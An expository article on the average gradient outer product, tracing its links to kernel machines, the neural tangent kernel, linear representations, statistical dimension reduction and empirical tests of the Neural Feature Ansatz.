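# The average gradient outer product and related methods for finding the directions a neural network uses

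## What does it mean for a network to learn features?

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is a matrix that ranks the directions in a predictor's input by how strongly the predictor's output changes along them. Machine learning researchers use it to describe what neural networks learn during training. They also use it in an algorithm called the Recursive Feature Machine, which gives simpler models the same kind of learning. Some researchers now run this algorithm on the internals of large language models to look for directions associated with named concepts. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed both the description and the algorithm in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, starting from an older contrast between neural networks and kernel machines.

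### Layers, weights and directions

A neural network turns an input into an output in a series of steps, its layers. The input is a list of numbers (a colour photograph of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 of them). Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. A common choice, called ReLU, replaces negative entries with zero. Writing $x$ for the input, $W_i$ for the weights of layer $i$ and $\sigma$ for the nonlinear function,

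$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_{i+1} = \sigma(W_i h_i).$$

The intermediate lists $h_2, h_3, \dots$ are the network's activations, and the last layer combines the final list into a prediction. Training by gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error on examples with known answers.

A list of $d$ numbers is also a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector $v$ of length one, and the dot product $v^\top h$ measures how far the activations $h$ lie along it. A direction can stand for a property of the input, such as how much brighter the left half of a photograph is than the right. The vector for this property has equal positive entries for the pixels in the left half and equal negative entries for those in the right half. Its dot product with the photograph is large when the left half is brighter, although no single pixel carries that information.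 A layer computes dot products like this when it multiplies its input by a weight matrix, one for each row of the matrix.

### Eigenvectors

A layer amplifies some directions more than others. A two-by-two case is enough to see it:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $W$ sends $(1,1)$ to $(3,3)$, which is three times as long, and leaves $(1,-1)$ unchanged. The second matrix, $W^\top W$, determines how much $W$ stretches any vector $v$, because the squared length of $Wv$ equals $v^\top W^\top W v$. It sends $(1,1)$ to $(9,9)$ and leaves $(1,-1)$ unchanged. A vector that a matrix only rescales is an eigenvector of that matrix, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are therefore 9 and 1, the squares of $W$'s two stretching factors.

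Every symmetric matrix (one whose entry in row $i$, column $j$ equals its entry in row $j$, column $i$) has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other. With $v_1, \dots, v_d$ scaled to length one and $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ for their eigenvalues, the matrix is the sum

$$M = \lambda_1 v_1 v_1^\top + \dots + \lambda_d v_d v_d^\top,$$

where $v v^\top$, the outer product of $v$ with itself, is the square table of all products of pairs of its entries. Sorting the eigenvalues therefore sorts the directions. The top eigenvector is the direction of unit length for which $v^\top M v$ is largest, which in the example is the direction that the layer amplifies most.

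The diagonal of the matrix contains less information than the full matrix. In the example, the layer responds three times as strongly to equal changes in both inputs as to opposite ones, but the diagonal entries, both 5, show only that it is equally sensitive to each input alone. Papers on images often plot the diagonal anyway, because it has one entry per input number and can be displayed as an image.

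### Prediction by similarity

A kernel machine has no layers. It keeps its training examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and predicts the answer for a new input from how similar that input is to each of them:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K(x_i, x).$$

The kernel $K$ measures the similarity between two inputs. The Laplace kernel, a standard choice, is $K(x,z) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x - z \rVert)$. It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls. Fitting the machine means finding the coefficients $\alpha_i$. If $K$ also stands for the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training examples, and $y$ for their known answers, then $\alpha = K^{-1}y$ makes the predictions match the training answers exactly. A common variant, $\alpha = (K + \lambda I)^{-1}y$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive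 number, makes the coefficients smaller but the match less exact.

Suppose two training examples are at distance 1 and have answers 1 and 0, and $\gamma$ is chosen so that their similarity is 0.5. The equations give $\alpha_1 = 4/3$ and $\alpha_2 = -2/3$. Halfway between the examples, the similarity to each is about 0.71, and the prediction is 0.47.

In its classical form the kernel is fixed before training, so training can change the $\alpha_i$ but not how similarity is measured. The Laplace kernel shows why this is a handicap. It gives equal weight to equal differences in any coordinate, so when the task is to detect whether people in photographs wear glasses, a pixel of wallpaper counts as much as a pixel on the bridge of the nose.

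A kernel $K(x,z)$ is also the dot product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(z)$ for some transformation $\phi$ of the inputs, so kernel regression is linear regression on transformed data. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) uses this to write both kernel methods and deep networks as a sum $\sum_j w_j \phi_j(x)$. A kernel method learns the $w_j$ with the $\phi_j$ fixed, while a deep network also adapts the $\phi_j$ to the data.

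### Networks that behave like kernel machines

Some networks don't adapt them, or hardly do. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, looked at what one step of training does to a network's output. Let $\theta_p$ run over all the weights, and let the network take a small gradient step of size $\eta$ on one training example $x'$ with answer $y'$, under squared error. To first order its output at any other input $x$ changes by

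$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)\,\Theta(x,x'), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}.$$

The function $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Two inputs are similar under it if the same weights influence the output at both. (These derivatives are taken with respect to the weights. The AGOP uses derivatives with respect to the input.)

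In an ordinary network, $\Theta$ changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, with the initial weights scaled in a particular way, $\Theta$ stops depending on the random starting weights and stays constant throughout training. Roughly, this is because so many weights contribute to the output that each needs to change only by a vanishing amount to fit the training data. The limiting kernel depends on the network's depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the training answers. Training such a network on squared error then amounts to kernel regression with a fixed kernel, apart from a contribution from the random starting function.

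*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that this effect comes from the scale of the model's output rather than from its width. If almost any model that outputs zero at the start has its output multiplied by a large number $\alpha$, weight changes of order $1/\alpha$ are enough to fit the data, and the model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. The paper called this lazy training and tested it with $\alpha = 10^7$ on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A widened VGG-11, an image network, reached a test accuracy of 89.7% with normal training and 61.7% with lazy training. A widened ResNet, another image network, reached 91.0% with normal training and 56.7% with lazy training.

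Those gaps overstate how much a fixed kernel reduces accuracy. The lazy networks failed to fit even their own training data, reaching only 61.0% and 55.0% on it, which Chizat and colleagues attributed to a badly conditioned linear problem. Other methods with fixed features reached up to 84.2% on the same photographs without artificially enlarging the training set. A fairer estimate of ordinary training's advantage in this comparison is perhaps seven points rather than thirty.

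Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied a family of rules for scaling the initial weights and the learning rate with width. They proved that if a rule keeps training stable and lets the function change, the infinite-width limit is either a network whose last-layer activations change during training or a kernel method with a fixed kernel, but not both. The usual default scaling and the scaling of Jacot and colleagues both lead to a kernel method, while a modified scaling that Yang and Hu called µP leads to activations that change. They compared the two kinds of limit on Word2Vec, a task in which a network learns a vector for each word. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, while in the µP limit, cities and states separated into two groups. The theorem applies only at infinite width, so a finite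 network with default scaling may still learn features. In practice, networks often operate far from the kernel limit, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) note in their review, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*.

### Feature learning as a change of representation

For the AGOP, feature learning means the change in a network's internal representation during training. Radhakrishnan and colleagues demonstrate this with the glasses task. They trained two networks, each with two hidden layers, on photographs of celebrities. In one, they froze the first layer at its random starting weights; in the other, they trained every layer. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the fully trained network made far fewer errors on new photographs. The diagonal of $W_1^\top W_1$, plotted as an image, did not change for the frozen layer. For the trained layer, it became a pattern shaped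 like a pair of glasses, because the network had learned to amplify the pixels relevant to the task.

Theoretical results on the early phase are similar, at least for small networks. In *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) proved that for two-layer networks in a high-dimensional limit, a single large gradient step replaces the starting kernel with one that depends on the data and boosts directions aligned with the target function.

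Papers disagree about where to draw the line between lazy and feature learning. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) calls learning lazy if the NTK stays constant and rich if it changes. But *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that features can be meaningfully defined even in the lazy regime, and that these features evolve during training. Jacot and colleagues had left room for this view by remarking that individual activations change less as width grows, while their collective change remains significant. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what counts as a feature. Neither paper disputes that the kernel is constant in the infinite-width limit that Jacot and colleagues studied.

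### Concepts as directions

The glasses network amplified directions in its input. Much work on language models makes a stronger assumption about the activations inside a network, called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, many concepts that people recognise, such as sentiment or truthfulness, correspond to directions in activation space. In the classic example, the word vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is roughly the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman", as if one direction stood for gender.

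The evidence for the linear representation hypothesis is mixed. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the problems on one test of word analogies but under 30% on a larger one. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as linear directions, from a weak version, that networks represent some of them that way. Other researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, such as representations of the days of the week that lie on a circle. The weak version has plenty of supporting cases but is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues find that a large share of the papers that invoke the hypothesis assume it to justify a linear method.

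Whether one finds a linear feature in a network also depends on which concept one looks for. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear predictors that used the network's activations to identify whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the predictors instead identified whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The activations already contained the information in linear form, but the experimenters had first looked for the piece's color instead of its owner.

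*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: activations are built up linearly from features, and a linear readout can recover each feature from those activations. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because features that share the same space can interfere with each other.

Two techniques use the hypothesis. A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read a label, such as "this text is deceptive", from a network's activations. Steering means adding a multiple of a concept's direction to a model's activations while it generates text, to push the output towards that concept.

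Both need a direction, and quite different directions can detect the same concept well. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts in six language models. For each pair, they averaged the activations over stories that express a concept and subtracted the average over stories that express its opposite. With only eight stories on each side, the resulting direction ranked a new story of the first kind above one of the second kind 81 to 93% of the time, depending on the model (medians over concepts). Yet two directions computed from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means the same direction, so they were more than 60 degrees apart. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine similarity rose above 0.9, so more data largely removed the instability in this case.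 But the model may still not rely on the resulting direction for anything.

A trained predictor takes in hundreds or thousands of numbers, but its output may depend on only a few combinations of them. The problem is to find those combinations from the predictor.

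## What does the average gradient outer product measure?

For a predictor $f$ with $d$ input coordinates and one output, the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the list of the $d$ rates at which the output changes with each coordinate at the point $x$. A step of small length $\epsilon$ in a direction $v$ changes the output by about $\epsilon\, v^\top \nabla f(x)$. The AGOP is the average, over $n$ data points, of the gradient multiplied by its own transpose:

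$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$

The average gradient outer product is a symmetric $d \times d$ matrix. Each diagonal entry is the mean squared rate of change of the output with respect to one coordinate. The entry in row $j$, column $k$ is the average product of the rates for coordinates $j$ and $k$, so it is positive if the output tends to rise with both or fall with both.

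For any direction $v$ of length one,

$$v^\top G v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(v^\top \nabla f(x_i)\bigr)^2 ,$$

which is the mean squared slope of the predictor along $v$. Each eigenvalue is therefore the mean squared slope along its eigenvector, as Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, point out. The top eigenvector is the direction along which the output is steepest on average. Because the slopes enter as squares, a slope of 2 at one point and −2 at another don't cancel. An eigenvalue of zero means that the predictor is flat along that direction at every data point.

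A predictor with $c$ outputs has one gradient per output. Stacked as rows, these gradients form the Jacobian $J(x)$, a matrix with $c$ rows and $d$ columns, and the AGOP becomes

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i)^\top J(x_i).$$

*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition with transposed notation. The matrix equals the sum of the AGOPs of the separate outputs, so an output with a larger numerical range contributes more. *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct* (2020) had already extended the matrix to classification with several classes.

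The same formula can be applied inside a network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues treat the part of the network from layer $i$ onwards as a predictor $f_i$ that takes the activations $h_i$ entering that layer as input. Averaging the outer products of $\nabla f_i(h_i)$ then ranks directions in activation space instead of directions in the data.

### Three examples

Take $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$. The gradient is $(3,1)$ everywhere, so

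$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top eigenvector is $(3,1)/\sqrt{10}$, with eigenvalue 10. The perpendicular direction, $(1,-3)/\sqrt{10}$, has eigenvalue 0, because raising $x_1$ by 1 and lowering $x_2$ by 3 doesn't change the output. The diagonal entries, 9 and 1, show that the output is more sensitive to $x_1$ than to $x_2$, but not that the output depends on only one combination of the two.

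Constantine and colleagues illustrate this point with the function $\exp(0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2)$ on a square around the origin. One standard way to rank the inputs is to raise each by 0.1 from zero, which increases the output from 1 to 1.0725 for $x_1$ and to 1.0305 for $x_2$. Another is to divide the output's variance over the square between the inputs, which gives 0.1915 for $x_1$ and 0.0361 for $x_2$. Both methods rank $x_1$ first, but neither shows that the function is constant along $(0.3,-0.7)$ and therefore depends on only one input after a rotation.

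Now take $f(x) = x_1x_2$, where the inputs are independent and standard normal (mean 0, variance 1), and add a third input $x_3$ that the function ignores. The gradient is $(x_2, x_1, 0)$, and

$$\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top = \begin{pmatrix} x_2^2 & x_1x_2 & 0 \\ x_1x_2 & x_1^2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

in the limit of many data points, because $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ average 1 and $x_1x_2$ averages 0. The average gradient is zero in all three coordinates. So are the coefficients of a linear regression: the one for $x_1$, for instance, is the average of $x_1 \cdot x_1x_2 = x_1^2x_2$, which is 0. Anyone relying on either method would conclude that none of the inputs matters, whereas the AGOP separates $x_1$ and $x_2$ from $x_3$.

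However, the AGOP does not single out $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the axes. Its two nonzero eigenvalues are equal, so every direction in the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is an eigenvector, and software will return an arbitrary pair. The function is about as simple in terms of $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, since $x_1x_2$ is a quarter of the difference between their squares. When eigenvalues are equal or nearly equal, the AGOP identifies the space that their eigenvectors span, but interpreting any one of those eigenvectors is risky.

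The last example concerns units. In $3x_1 + x_2$, suppose someone measures $x_1$ in millimetres instead of centimetres, so that its values become ten times larger. With $z_1 = 10x_1$ the same predictor is $0.3z_1 + x_2$, and the matrix is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its top eigenvector is about $(0.29, 0.96)$, so it now points mostly along $x_2$ instead of $x_1$, although the predictions have not changed. The AGOP depends on the units of the inputs because it measures change in output per unit of input.

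This change of units does little harm when there is only one relevant direction, because the dot product of the new eigenvector with the new inputs is still proportional to $3x_1+x_2$. When there are several, it can change their ranking. For $x_1x_2$, it turns the diagonal from $(1,1,0)$ into $(0.01,1,0)$, so someone who kept only the top eigenvector would discard $x_1$. The zero for $x_3$ is the only entry that stays the same under any rescaling.

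A common remedy is to standardise the inputs first. Xia, in *A Constructive Approach to the Estimation of Dimension Reduction Directions*, suggests transforming the inputs so that they are uncorrelated with variance 1, then converting the directions back to the original units. This ranks the directions by how much the output changes per standard deviation of input. The convention is sensible, but a different one would change the ranking.

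### Functions of a few combinations

Both $3x_1+x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ are multi-index models, functions that depend on their input only through a few linear combinations of the coordinates. In general such a function has the form

$$f(x) = g(Ux),$$

where $U$ has $r$ rows of length one at right angles to each other, $r$ is much smaller than $d$, and $g$ is any differentiable function of $r$ numbers. The rows of $U$ span the relevant directions, and the AGOP stays inside that span:

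$$\nabla f(x) = U^\top \nabla g(Ux) \quad \text{(by the chain rule)},$$

$$G = U^\top \Bigl[\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i \nabla g(Ux_i)\,\nabla g(Ux_i)^\top\Bigr] U .$$

If $v$ is orthogonal to every row of $U$, then $Uv = 0$ and therefore $Gv = 0$. Every eigenvector of $G$ with a nonzero eigenvalue therefore lies in the span of the rows. These eigenvectors fill the whole span unless $g$ is flat along the same combination of the relevant directions at every data point.

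The span of the rows of $U$ is unique, but $U$ itself is not, since one can rotate its rows and adjust $g$ to compensate. Statisticians call the smallest such span the central subspace and distinguish two versions. *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies the central mean subspace, which contains everything relevant to the average output for a given input. Xia studies the subspace that contains everything relevant to the output's whole distribution. If the output is $x_1$ plus random noise multiplied by $x_2$, its average depends only on $x_1$ but its spread depends on $x_2$, so $x_2$ belongs only to Xia's version. A predictor fitted by squared error estimates the average, so we shouldn't expect its AGOP to include $x_2$.

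Knowing the subspace can greatly reduce the data needed. Yuan and colleagues note that when a function is known only to have a bounded slope, the error of a regression estimate from $n$ examples with $d$ inputs falls at a rate of about $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. Projecting the inputs onto $k$ relevant directions first could improve this to $n^{-1/(k+2)}$. At those rates, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data with ten inputs and 16 times as much with two relevant directions.

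### Principal components and saliency maps

Principal component analysis resembles the AGOP, but it finds the directions in which the inputs vary most, using their covariance matrix and ignoring the output. In the $x_1x_2$ example, all three inputs have variance 1, so principal component analysis doesn't rank any of them above the others. If $x_3$ had variance 100, it would be the top direction, even though the function doesn't depend on it.

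The AGOP is a kind of principal component analysis applied to the gradients instead of the inputs. Unlike the usual kind, it does not subtract the mean. Subtracting the mean gradient would reduce the AGOP of $3x_1+x_2$ to zero, because this function has the same gradient everywhere.

A saliency map is the gradient at one input. For an image classifier, researchers usually plot the gradient's size at each pixel to explain how the model classified one photograph. The gradient of $x_1x_2$ at the point $(2, 0.1, 5)$ is $(0.1, 2, 0)$, so $x_2$ appears to matter twenty times as much as $x_1$. At $(0.1, 2, 5)$, $x_1$ appears to matter twenty times as much as $x_2$. The AGOP averages over many inputs, so it doesn't depend on the choice of a single point, and its off-diagonal entries also show which coordinates act together.

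Because the AGOP averages over inputs, it doesn't show where a direction matters. A direction with slope 10 on 1% of the inputs and slope 0 elsewhere gets an eigenvalue of 1, and so does a direction with slope 1 everywhere. Constantine and colleagues also warn that if a function varies only in a small part of its input space, a finite sample of gradients may miss the true directions. Their extreme example is a step function in many dimensions. For the same reason, a classifier needs a smooth score for its AGOP to be informative, because a hard yes-or-no answer has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

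### The statistical ancestors

Statisticians had looked for relevant directions for decades before anyone computed an AGOP for a neural network. They started from a table of inputs and outputs, without a trained predictor to differentiate, and some of their early methods did not use gradients.

Ker-Chau Li's sliced inverse regression (1991) estimates the average input as a function of the output, the reverse of ordinary regression. It sorts the examples by output, cuts them into slices, and averages the inputs within each slice. If the average input shifts from slice to slice along some direction, that direction is relevant, and the top eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the slice averages estimate the relevant directions. The method takes little computation, and its error falls quickly, like $n^{-1/2}$ for $n$ examples. But it requires a condition on how the inputs are distributed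 relative to the unknown subspace, and it can miss directions. Yuan and colleagues give the standard example, a function such as $x_1^2$ with normal inputs. The inputs $x_1$ and $-x_1$ fall in the same slice, so every slice average is zero.

Li's second method, principal Hessian directions (1992), uses the average matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. For standard normal inputs, this matrix equals the average of $y\,(xx^\top - I)$, where $y$ is the output, so again it can be estimated without computing derivatives. The method finds the $x_1$ direction for $x_1^2$, whose second derivative is 2 everywhere, but misses it for $x_1^3$, whose second derivative, $6x_1$, averages to zero.

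Another early approach estimated the average gradient. This works for a function of a single combination as long as the slopes don't cancel. For independent standard normal inputs and unlimited data, the methods recover the following directions:

| Function | Average gradient | Sliced inverse regression | Average Hessian | AGOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2$ | none | none | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_1^3$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | none | $x_1$ |
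| $x_1x_2$ | none | none | $x_1$, $x_2$ | $x_1$, $x_2$ |

The AGOP succeeds in every row, but the comparison assumes that the gradients are known. A statistician has to estimate them from noisy data, which is now the difficult step.

Hristache, Juditsky and colleagues (2001), in *Structure Adaptive Approach for Dimension Reduction*, used the same matrix, the average outer product of the regression function's gradient at the data points. They cited Samarov (1993) for the fact that its first eigenvector is the direction of greatest variation. One can estimate the gradient at a point by fitting a plane to the examples in a window around that point and taking the plane's slope. In many dimensions, however, the window must be very large to hold enough examples. If ten inputs are spread evenly over a cube, a smaller cube that holds 1% of the examples must cover 63% of the range of every input,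 and a plane fitted over such a distance estimates the local slope poorly.

Hristache and colleagues got around this by iterating. They first use round windows to estimate the gradients, which give rough directions. In the next pass, they shrink each window along those directions and stretch it along the others, where the function should be nearly flat, so the window gains examples without distorting the slope. The better gradients then give better directions, and the procedure repeats. In practice, they averaged the gradient against a fixed set of test functions instead of estimating the full matrix. They proved an error rate of $n^{-1/2}$ when there are at most three relevant directions.

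*An adaptive estimation of dimension reduction space* (Xia, Tong and colleagues, 2002) introduced minimum average variance estimation, which searches directly for the directions that make the local fits most accurate. Later papers also cite it for the simpler outer product of gradients estimator. This estimator takes the slope of the local fit at each data point, averages the outer products of the slopes, and keeps the first $k$ eigenvectors, as described in *Fusing Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Neural Networks* (2021), which developed a neural-network counterpart. The result can also serve as a starting point for minimum average variance estimation.

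Xia later combined the outer product with the iteration. The algorithm starts with ordinary distances between inputs, fits local slopes, and averages their outer products into a matrix $\hat\Sigma$. It then weights the examples using the transformed differences $\hat\Sigma^{1/2}(x_i - x_j)$, refits the slopes, and repeats until $\hat\Sigma$ settles. To recover the subspace for the whole distribution, Xia applied these fits to an estimate of the output's probability density instead of the output itself. The later Recursive Feature Machine uses a similar loop, but usually with a kernel machine in place of the local linear fits.

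The expected gradient outer product is the same matrix averaged over the whole input distribution instead of a sample. The thesis *Discriminative Learning of Similarity and Group Equivariant Representations* (2018) used it to define distances between inputs for regression and classification. This doesn't require a multi-index model, because giving more weight to differences along the directions that matter most helps even if every direction matters somewhat.

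Engineers arrived at the same matrix while working on a different problem. For Constantine and colleagues, $f$ is a computer simulation that is too slow to run for every setting of its parameters. They assume that its gradient can be computed exactly, and they average the outer products over sampled settings. Because the function is known, the only error in the matrix comes from sampling a limited number of settings. They then build a faster approximation of $f$ on the span of the top eigenvectors, which they call the active subspace, a term from Russi's 2010 doctoral thesis. One of their applications is a physical model with 100 random parameters.

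A trained neural network is more like an engineer's simulation than a statistician's table of data, because software can compute its gradient exactly at any point, even with thousands of inputs, without windows for local fits. The average gradient outer product existed before the work of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who note its relation to the expected gradient outer product for the first layer of a network with one output. They proposed computing it at the input of every layer and conjectured that the layer's weights come to match it (the Neural Feature Ansatz). They also paired it with kernel machines fitted to all the data at once, whereas the statisticians had used local fits.

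### The fitted predictor and the true function

The AGOP of a network uses exact gradients of the fitted predictor, which may differ from the function that produced the data. It therefore gives the relevant directions of the network's function, whether or not the network has learned the right rule. Hristache and colleagues instead wanted those of the unknown true function.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to tell trucks from planes on 1,000 photographs, after adding a small star to the upper left corner of each, gold for trucks and black for planes. The diagonal of the AGOP, plotted as an image, showed that the network relied on the star alone. This described the network correctly but gave no information about what trucks and planes look like.

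They found a similar problem in unaltered photographs. A network trained to detect lipstick reached 90.79% accuracy on new photographs of celebrities, yet the AGOP's diagonal was concentrated on the eyes. They checked this by editing the test photographs. Replacing everyone's lips with the same person's lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eye region that the AGOP had marked lowered it by 27.22%, to not much better than guessing. Perhaps people who wear lipstick also tend to wear eye make-up. The edits are stronger evidence than the plot of the diagonal, because they show how changing the input affects the predictions.

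A predictor whose values are far off can also have a good AGOP, because its gradients only need to lie in the right subspace. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove this for certain kernel predictors in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*.

Correlated inputs create a subtler problem. Suppose the true function is $3x_1+x_2$ and a third input $x_3$ happens to equal $x_1$ in every example. The predictor

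$$\hat f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 + 100\,(x_1 - x_3)$$

is then right on all the data. Its gradient is $(103, 1, -100)$, and the top eigenvector of its AGOP is about $(0.72, 0.01, -0.70)$. This is almost exactly the direction in which $x_1$ and $x_3$ move apart, which they never do in the data. Training that penalises large weights would favour $1.5x_1 + x_2 + 1.5x_3$ instead, with a very different AGOP and the same predictions on every example.

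In this situation the true answer is undefined too, because no smallest subspace exists. $3x_1+x_2$ and $x_2+3x_3$ each suffice to predict the output, but they point in different directions. Yuan and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that inputs can fall anywhere in the space. Real inputs often break this assumption. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly equal. The AGOP's top directions may then depend partly on how the predictor behaves on inputs that never occur.

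## Do the weights of trained networks match it?

Any differentiable predictor has an AGOP, whether it is a neural network, a kernel machine or a physics simulation. A neural network also has weights, and a layer's weights could amplify directions that hardly affect the output. In a December 2022 preprint, Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that training instead leads each layer to amplify a direction according to how strongly the output responds to it.

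### The Neural Feature Ansatz

For a layer with weights $W_i$, the neural feature matrix (NFM) is $W_i^\top W_i$, which determines how much the layer stretches each direction. The weights factor as $W_i = USV^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are input directions, the diagonal matrix $S$ holds their stretching factors, and $U$ rotates or reflects the result. Since $W_i^\top W_i = VS^2V^\top$, the NFM keeps the directions and stretching factors but drops $U$, so two layers that stretch the same directions by the same factors have the same NFM even if they pass the results to different neurons.

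The Neural Feature Ansatz (NFA) is the conjecture that at every layer of a trained, fully connected network,

$$W_i^\top W_i \;\propto\; G_i ,$$

where $G_i$ is the AGOP at the input of layer $i$, averaged over the training examples. If the eigenvalues of $G_i$ are 9 and 1, for instance, the layer should stretch the first eigenvector three times as much as the second. Later papers often replace the AGOP by a power of it. Mallinar and colleagues use the square root for networks with one hidden layer, in which case the ratio of the stretching factors would be about 1.7 instead of 3.

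The two sides of the formula are not independent, because the input to layer $i$ can affect the output only after $W_i$ has multiplied it. By the chain rule,

$$G_i = W_i^\top Q_i W_i ,$$

where $Q_i$ is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to the layer's output $W_ih_i$, before the nonlinear function. Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, builds on this identity. If $Q_i$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the ansatz holds exactly. If the layer responds to only one direction, so that $W_i = uv^\top$, both matrices are multiples of $vv^\top$ whatever $Q_i$ is (unless the AGOP is zero). Some agreement is therefore guaranteed by algebra, and a test of the ansatz is most informative for layers that use many directions.

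### What the correlation measures

Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured the match with a Pearson correlation. They treated each matrix as a list of entries, subtracted the mean from each list, and took the cosine similarity of the results. The correlation equals 1 whenever one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, so it suits a claim that the two are proportional with an unknown constant.

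But a few large entries can dominate the correlation. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 10, 3 and 1 has a correlation of 0.95 with the matrix that keeps the 10 and replaces everything else with zero, even though this removes two of the three directions. Its correlation with its own square, which has entries 100, 9 and 1, is 0.98. So a correlation above 0.95 is good evidence that two matrices agree on their largest entries, but not that they agree on the weaker directions. It also can't show whether the NFM is proportional to the AGOP or to its square root.

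Small matrices pose another problem. If both have a heavy diagonal and little else, they correlate well even when their off-diagonal entries are unrelated.

### Fully connected networks

The largest test used 121 tabular classification tasks, with about 29 input columns on average. For each task, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 1,024 units for 500 epochs. The median correlation between the trained NFMs and the AGOPs was above 0.85.

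They also trained narrower networks, with five hidden layers of 64 units, on six image tasks. Five of these used photographs of celebrities from the CelebA collection, and the sixth was to read house numbers in street photographs (SVHN). The paper's opening figure shows first-layer correlations for four of the face tasks, all 0.97 or higher. The full results by layer are more mixed:

| Layer | Smiling | Glasses | Rosy cheeks | 5 o'clock shadow | Necktie | SVHN |
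|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.970 | 0.952 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.958 | 0.920 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.942 | 0.694 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.943 | 0.774 |
| 4 | 0.972 | 0.732 | 0.777 | 0.923 | 0.901 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 0.962 | 0.817 | 0.595 |

The first layer of these networks takes 27,648 numbers per face, so its NFM has more than 760 million entries, and a correlation of 0.99 between matrices of that size is not a coincidence. The correlation is lower in the middle layers. For glasses, it drops to 0.69 in the third layer and returns to 0.99 in the fifth.

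For SVHN, the match falls from layer to layer and ends at 0.60. SVHN is the only one of the six tasks with ten classes instead of two. Its layers presumably need more directions, so there are more relative sizes that the ansatz must predict correctly.

### The starting weights

Two choices in these experiments favour agreement. Radhakrishnan and colleagues started the first layer's weights close to zero, with a standard deviation of $10^{-4}$ for the tables and $10^{-6}$ for the photographs. They also subtracted each layer's starting weights from its final weights before computing the trained NFM. With $W_0$ for the starting weights and $\Delta$ for the change during training,

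$$W^\top W = W_0^\top W_0 + W_0^\top \Delta + \Delta^\top W_0 + \Delta^\top\Delta .$$

The ansatz is about the left-hand side, but the tests compared the AGOP with only the last term. The difference between the two is negligible for a first layer whose weights start near zero, but it may be large for a layer with ordinary random starting weights.

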